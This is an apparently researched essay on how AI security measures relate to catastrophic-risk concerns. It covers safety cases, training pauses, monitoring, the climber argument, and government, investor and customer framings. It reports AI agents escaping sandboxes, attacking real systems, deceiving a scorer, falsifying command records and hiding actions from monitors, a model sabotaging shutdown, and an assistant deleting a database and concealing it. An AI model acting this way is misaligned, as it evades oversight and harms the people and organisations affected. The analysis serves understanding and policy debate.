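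To reach this decision, OpenAI only had to see that the new model was worse than the one its customers already had. It did not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. People worried about loss of control would welcome the same decision, because deception and ignoring limits are early forms of what they fear. But OpenAI hopes to train new versions from the same base model, so the benefit will last only if the next round of training corrects the fault.

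### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies should be able to make such a case for developing a system as well as for deploying it.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, its senior reviewers would include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any reviewer could veto the run. The managers in charge would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

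OpenAI's guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment training. A safety case built on them might make three claims:

1. The model cannot reach the internet or any system outside its sandbox. As evidence, the developer could report that its strongest models had tried to break out and failed.
2. If the model attempts something harmful, staff will find out in time to stop it. The developer could report how much planted misbehaviour its monitors caught.
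3. The model is unlikely to make such an attempt. The developer could cite tests of smaller models and of earlier versions from the same run.

The claim about the model's intentions is the hardest to support, particularly before a training run, because training may change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important once the model has wider access.

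To address evaluation awareness, OpenAI's proposal would also have developers track how often a model recognises tests and stop work if the rate reaches a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This limit gives teams an incentive to make the model mention tests less often, which may be easier than making the tests realistic. The proposal reduces this danger by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that reward the model, so training does not directly teach it what to leave out.

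OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI companies cannot easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model by staff or customers. All the named reviewers work for the company that wants the new model. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would greatly improve on existing practice. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

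Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further around the start of December, proposing that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed limit on capability. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore gain dangerous abilities without passing a limit based on perplexity alone. This is a reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI suggests. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

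### The crash-test comparison

Some people think test results make AI look more dangerous than it is. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) says that testers had removed the safeguards in most of the more worrying AI incidents. He compares this to crash-testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking, which would destroy many dummies and might lead people to conclude wrongly that cars are inherently unsafe. Willison made a narrower point about AISI's July tests. He was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets, given that the institute had connected unfiltered agents to the internet.

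Hanania is right that nobody should read these results as accident rates for products, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks that Astra carried out in 29.2% of AISI's runs. Even a simple safeguard can help a lot. In OpenAI's tests of office work, Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, but in only 8.0% when OpenAI gave it the usual instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The same instructions lowered Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so most of Astra's advantage in these tests came from the model itself.

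Testers remove a model's safeguards on purpose to measure its underlying capability, as OpenAI says AISI did with Sol. This tests what the model could do if it lost its protections, which can happen when, for example, a user finds a jailbreak or a thief copies the weights.

Hanania's comparison also holds only if a model tested without its filters stays in the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested with their filters off. Unlike cars, models can try to get around their safeguards, and AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

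Results with and without safeguards are most useful together. Suppose a model attempts a harmful attack in 29.2% of a certain kind of task, and its safeguards miss one attempt in 100. The rate in use is then

0.292 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3%,

or about 2,900 attacks in a million such tasks. Few customers would ever set a task like AISI's, so the real number could be far smaller. But if the model made the attempt in only 0.4% of tasks, the same safeguards would let through about 40 in a million. A developer who published only the rate with safeguards on could not show how much of its product's safety would survive if they failed.

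## Whether security work and catastrophic-risk work help or hinder each other

There are two arguments that security work and catastrophic-risk work conflict. Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. Three philosophers argue that good safety measures could make a catastrophe worse by letting developers keep building more powerful systems.

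### Attention, money and researchers' time

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Korman and the Breakthrough Journal writers have since made similar complaints. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People can care about both unless concern about one crowds out concern about the other.

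Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, then rated their concern about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants more overall. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, treats this as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

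A person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of fraud, but institutions have limited time, and a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend that time on fraud. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

The evidence about institutions is thinner and is mostly argument. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the same review cites, argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into two testable steps. Talk of extinction would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment, that then takes attention from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the growing fear of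 extinction, and more investment need not reduce attention to present harms. A more plausible mechanism involves technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

Proposed laws offer a partial test of whether talk of extinction displaces laws on present harms. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five elements for American legislation on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. None of the five is specifically about job losses or discrimination. But according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls the list a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws, so states could still regulate other harms. To show displacement, critics would need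 to find a bill on present harms that lost time or votes because of talk of extinction.

Researchers' time is harder to trace. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define the field as mainly concerned with catastrophic harms from future systems. A 2022 overview of the field uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, where AGI means AI that is generally as capable as people. If universities and funders adopt this definition, someone who studies biased hiring software may not qualify for a safety grant. That is a reason to expect distraction, but measuring it would require counting grants, posts and papers over time.

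The answer also depends on which present harms people have in mind. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its research environments and expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers, according to Help Net Security. Concerns about catastrophe and about ordinary hacking both justify the extra computing, but these measures do little about other present harms, such as illustrators losing their jobs to AI.

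*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a society that no longer agrees on basic facts might handle a pandemic or an international crisis badly. This argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to study present harms. However, the paper calls for estimates of how likely such effects are, and it doesn't show how much to spend on that work.

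### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, accept that AI threatens humanity and argue that safety measures could increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Falling now would break a few bones, while falling from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

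Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
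4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not object to precautions like sterilising a scalpel, which does not make the scalpel more dangerous later.

**Optimists** reject premise 1. They think safety can improve faster than the danger grows, so that the failure never comes. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait gives AI more time to become powerful before the next one. The required success rate depends on how steeply the harm rises. Suppose a failure now would kill 10,000 people, a later failure would kill a million, and safety measures prevent any failure with probability *q* but otherwise only postpone it. They reduce the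 expected deaths only if

(1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 < 10,000, so *q* > 0.99.

If the later failure would kill only 20,000 people, *q* needs to exceed 0.5. These numbers are invented and leave out the benefits of AI.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become reliable enough, because it depends on fallible people and on physical devices such as power switches. They argue that near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if AI strengthened defence and attack equally, they argue, defence would sometimes fall behind for a while, and each lapse would do more harm than the last.

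**Mitigators** reject premise 2 because they think people can limit the damage when a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation relies on the same fallible people and cannot undo deaths. But they concede that the climber might be better off with handles fixed to the rock, which would help her go higher but also give her something to grab as she fell. A second network barrier around an AI agent is similar, since it makes an escape less likely and can also limit how far the agent gets.

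**Holists** look beyond the first failure. Some think a bigger failure would teach people more, and others think the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final disaster. In another version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, doing so makes the first attack larger but saves 2,000 lives.

Cappelen and colleagues say that holists challenge premise 3. But premise 3 holds in the terrorist example, because saving the village does make the first attack larger. Premise 2 fails instead, because a smaller first attack no longer means a better outcome overall. The terrorist example also makes it clearer that, while the climber stops climbing after a fall, AI companies might carry on after a disaster. If they did, withholding safety measures would add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

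Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure a catastrophe is inevitable. A smaller disaster might lead people to guard against a larger one, as the destruction of a village might lead a town to protect itself. They add that AI that looks safe may attract more investment and so bring a catastrophe sooner.

Premise 3 is partly a claim about how developers behave. Chalk is dangerous only because the climber uses it to keep climbing, but a security rule that forbids training until a developer complies could keep that developer from building more capable models. The pauses of 2026 are some of the first evidence of how AI companies respond.

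### The training pauses of 2026

| Month | What the company stopped or delayed | What it did in the meantime | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hardened its research environments, attacked them as a test and expanded monitoring | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Studied behaviour and safeguards in smaller runs | Until 28 August |
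| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Worked on alignment and security | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Had agents try to escape, then repaired the flaws they found | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic: its next pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training | Planned delay | From November to January |

OpenAI's first pauses disrupted its work. Help Net Security reports that the company also stopped using its advanced models in research clusters for tasks that could run code or reach the internet, and that meeting the new standards caused significant costs and delays. When OpenAI moved paused work to safer environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which suggests that the pause had delayed some of that research too.

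The August repairs were not enough. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of agents attack its own research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors." It made repairs and restarted training on 1 October. Some of those weaknesses probably existed when the largest run restarted in August.

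OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

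Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a stricter arrangement in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would be told so that they could pause related work. All of them would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. OpenAI's pauses were similar, but they involved only one company, followed an incident rather than a failed test, and did not oblige anyone else to stop.

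Anthropic's delay in November is different because no particular break-in prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that the wait could grow. If building each new model takes 90 days, the wait makes the cycle about 16% longer, but if AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the wait more than doubles the cycle. Even if building took no time, Anthropic could not complete more than 26 cycles a year. The wait would therefore slow development only a little now, but much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly, provided that Anthropic kept to it.

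Security failures stopped OpenAI's training for days or weeks, and repairing them gave the company a reason to continue. The comparison with the climber holds only if OpenAI would not otherwise have resumed training. If it would have resumed anyway, the repairs made the same development safer without adding to the eventual danger. The argument against giving developers better security is therefore weakest for those who would never stop.

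### Security and the calls to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach set thresholds of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which made security a condition of continuing. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The condition can therefore lapse when a rival is close behind, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

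In June, Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Noahpinion blog essay *Should we pace AI self improvement* interprets the letter as asking for the option to slow automated AI research, on the grounds that companies are close to fully automating it and that doing so would be dangerous.

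The letter proposes using a slower pace to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight," so security is one purpose of slowing down. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* found that phrase too vague and wanted the time spent on better ways to see what happens inside models, experienced independent auditors, and automating alignment research. Noahpinion interprets the letter as a call for the ability to slow down, which a company could support without slowing down yet.

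OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." He wants voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist, and then wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. He also expects confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more often, because models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without it.

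Here safety is clearly a condition of continuing. But Pachocki also says security is the best argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly, since defenders will need them against other people's AI. That argument could justify every new generation of models, because each one creates dangers that call for a stronger defender. Pachocki says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. Whether the safety condition or the security argument prevails will depend on how demanding the standards are and who can enforce them. His essay came out three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI announced on the same day that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

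Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly, so security cannot substitute for slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that current models would give researchers plenty to study and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would not halt training, but companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

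Amodei also considers security necessary for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants better protection against model theft and tighter limits on chip exports, so that China cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the old pledge, which depended on whether adequate safeguards were ready at the time. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he thinks even the best practices Anthropic has in mind are far too weak for superintelligence, and that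 Anthropic makes others race by racing to lead the industry.

Altman and Brockman later proposed agreed capability limits, which would again make security a condition of continued development, this time for the whole industry. Some security practitioners want much the same. Christopher Jess of the software security company Black Duck told SC Media that "we should make safety a condition of progress". Others were sceptical of a slowdown because it would require Russia and China to comply.

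### Shared tools, reports and small failures

Chain-of-thought monitoring already serves both kinds of work. OpenAI uses it to study how its models carry lessons from training into new situations and to catch agents that attack other systems. Pachocki admits that such advances have been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, training models on human ratings, which Cappelen and colleagues would call "chalk", made them better behaved and turned them into useful assistants that people would pay for.

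Tests of containment can also protect people who have nothing to do with AI. While its agents were attacking its own defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the software behind websites. The flaw could have let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

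Incident reports are useful for both security work and catastrophic-risk work. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each organisation could then look for damage and close the security gap. Alignment researchers could use the same records to study when agents break rules, if OpenAI shared enough detail with them.

Small incidents can also prompt action that warnings did not. Amodei gives the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace, although it injured nobody and cost little. He worried about what a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do. The break-in was far too small to count as a failure in Cappelen and colleagues' terms, but it still changed what companies did. If people keep learning from incidents this small, they don't need to let a disaster happen to learn from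 it, which weakens the case for withholding safety measures.

The break-in may also have given warnings of extinction a larger audience. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that the break-in was one reason, because it gave the public a tangible example of AI going wrong. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon offered no specific, correctable instances of negligence, and feared that his warning would lead to "terrible policy." METR and Redwood's findings in October were closer to what she wanted, and included a specific flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring.

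## How the measures are justified to governments, investors, customers and the public

Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone. Officials and executives who support safeguards against that danger often give other reasons for them, such as crime, foreign rivals, sales or public trust. These reasons may justify only some of the safeguards that people worried about extinction want.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

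On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It argued that the institute would help the economy grow by boosting public confidence in AI, which would lead more people to use it.

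Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Every example in the press release involves people misusing AI. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said Britain should not ignore such risks as it put AI into its economy and critical infrastructure, but he did not mention extinction.

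The AI Security Institute's staff continued to work on loss of control. In March 2025 the institute was hiring for its Control and Alignment teams and warned that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems. The institute reported that by February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 research projects, and that the institute and its partners had committed £27 million. In April it described tests of whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research. This work is more relevant to Christiano's worries than to fraud, yet the institute's *Our Research Agenda* introduces the whole programme as a response to security risks that hinder public trust and safe adoption.

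The new name therefore changed how the institute explained its research more than the research itself. The security explanation has also drawn criticism. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military uses of AI. It warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could themselves threaten national security.

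### The American centre

The American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, and the reasons given for its work changed more sharply than in Britain. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He said CAISI would sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and resist foreign regulation of American technology.

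The US Commerce Department did not list loss of control among CAISI's tasks. The closest task was looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. American models can also behave covertly, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they falsified records of their own commands.

Testing continued despite the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie interpreted it as the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reached a similar conclusion in May 2026, when the three companies agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they renegotiated to match the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier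 AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none for these evaluations.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 then made hacking ability the test for which models deserve special attention. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency controls the label "covered frontier model", which officials apply using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order also bars the use of its provisions to require a licence to develop or distribute a model. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies.

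### Loss of control in the European code

The European Union openly names loss of control as a risk. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers must also protect the model's weights and, in most cases, let independent outsiders evaluate the model.

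The legal justification for these measures is "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm to such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. European lawmakers could therefore require companies to look for signs of loss of control without first agreeing that AI might end humanity. However, the code lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could find the same behaviour in their models and reach different decisions about release.

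### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists the four things each company promised to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways;
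2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this.

According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signers believe companies should develop AI safely and in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". They also promise to monitor the "alignment" of their models. Trump signed the accord although he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He could accept the measures without accepting many safety researchers' argument for them.

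Recent security incidents probably made the accord's wording easier to accept. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the promise about hacking to incidents three signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments. Companies and officials could describe these incidents as security failures, even though safety researchers also saw them as early signs of loss of control.

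The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single testing method. It commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards, which may cause legal trouble. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn many of the accord's principles into law.

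On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and three other officials, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its members met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor saw enough, because each company can choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards.

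In his September essay, Amodei promised closer scrutiny than an audit by having outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine a research model months before its release, or one that the company never plans to release, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Their value will depend on the terms they work under. METR's agreement with OpenAI kept its investigators from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, and a permanent evaluator under similar limits could miss the most important failures.

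### Warning levels for security officials

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to present loss of control in terms security officials already know. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts indications and warning, a method American intelligence officers developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop movements. Kelly previously worked for the FBI and on the staff of the National Security Council.

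The method distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would be a warning sign if it occurred, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals;
- manipulating people or other AI systems;
- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
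- pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training;
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour.

One indication of resistance to shutdown comes from an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it in every model. One cited example of deception is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, although its users had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

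The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different products or uses, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
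| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, operators can restore a system to a safe state by normal means, while from level 4 up they might have to destroy something to regain control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw the need for such a scale in two crisis exercises, which showed that policymakers knew little about what loss of control would involve. They modeled it on Britain's terrorism threat levels, the American military's DEFCON scale and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Verma says policymakers need to ask the right questions and know when to intervene, but don't need to master the technical details. Kelly defines national security as protecting a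 society's ability to govern itself. By that definition, an AI system that escapes human control is a security threat whichever country built it.

This reframing skilfully raises the risk of loss of control without requiring officials to accept a forecast of extinction. But the argument from extreme harm remains. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make the risk a security priority.

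They take no position on the present level, and the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it would be to assign one. The agents were in a test, which points to level 1, but they also deceived a scorer, used stolen credentials and broke into a real company, which points to level 4. The levels also reflect only what people have noticed, so a system that hid well could keep the level low. Terrorism levels estimate how likely an attack is, and an official used to them might mistake a low level for evidence that little is going to happen. MIRI would expect the most dangerous kind of system to cause this mistake.

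### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word the possibility of an AI company ending civilisation. In its later filing, Anthropic said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that models could resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation.

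Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's filing, or about 28%. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with the filing of SpaceX, an AI rival, where risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%. These page counts do not measure how dangerous either company is. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks. They have good reason to, since investors may sue over a danger that a company failed to mention.

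The filing presents harm to the world as a risk to the business. For example, Anthropic says that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It says this could lead to more safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation, all of which could hurt the company. It adds that a serious incident at another developer could damage the whole industry, which gives investors a reason to care about rivals' security as well.

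But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, which CBS News reports could be over $1 trillion in Anthropic's case. As with protection against theft, a safeguard against a much costlier disaster may therefore be worth its price to the world but not to the company. In the extreme case of extinction, share prices cannot be expected to reflect the risk properly, because no investor would survive to collect on a bet that it was coming.

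In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders said the company exists largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. Mint reports that Anthropic presents its share offering as a step towards reducing those dangers. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News that the company is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety may fall behind.

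### What customers hear

AI companies usually emphasize control when they justify the measures to business customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Amodei told Fortune companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, Anthropic can reduce catastrophic risk by building the models its customers already want.

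Guidance written for businesses supports the first half of his claim. Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, published an Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in 2025. It classifies threats to AI systems by the attacker's goals and methods, and covers harmful outputs as well as attacks on models and agents. CoSAI's advice to limit what an agent may do with a booking system has a similar purpose. The risk of leaking a customer database is enough reason for a manager to follow either, whatever the manager thinks about superintelligence.

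The two interests differ when a safeguard protects people other than the customer. A hotel that buys an AI assistant wants it to keep to the hotel's own bookings. The hotel gains nothing directly when the developer puts a second network barrier around an experimental model that no hotel will use. That barrier could have protected Hugging Face in July, but the developer would have needed a reason other than customer demand to pay for it.

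Customers may also want fewer limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Some people in Silicon Valley say Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei exaggerates the dangers of AI to improve the company's reputation and business, and others call its approach "safety theater". When CBS News asked him about this in November 2025 (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*), he replied that people can already verify some of what the company says, that the rest depends on the future, and that Anthropic will not always be right but is "calling it as best we can."

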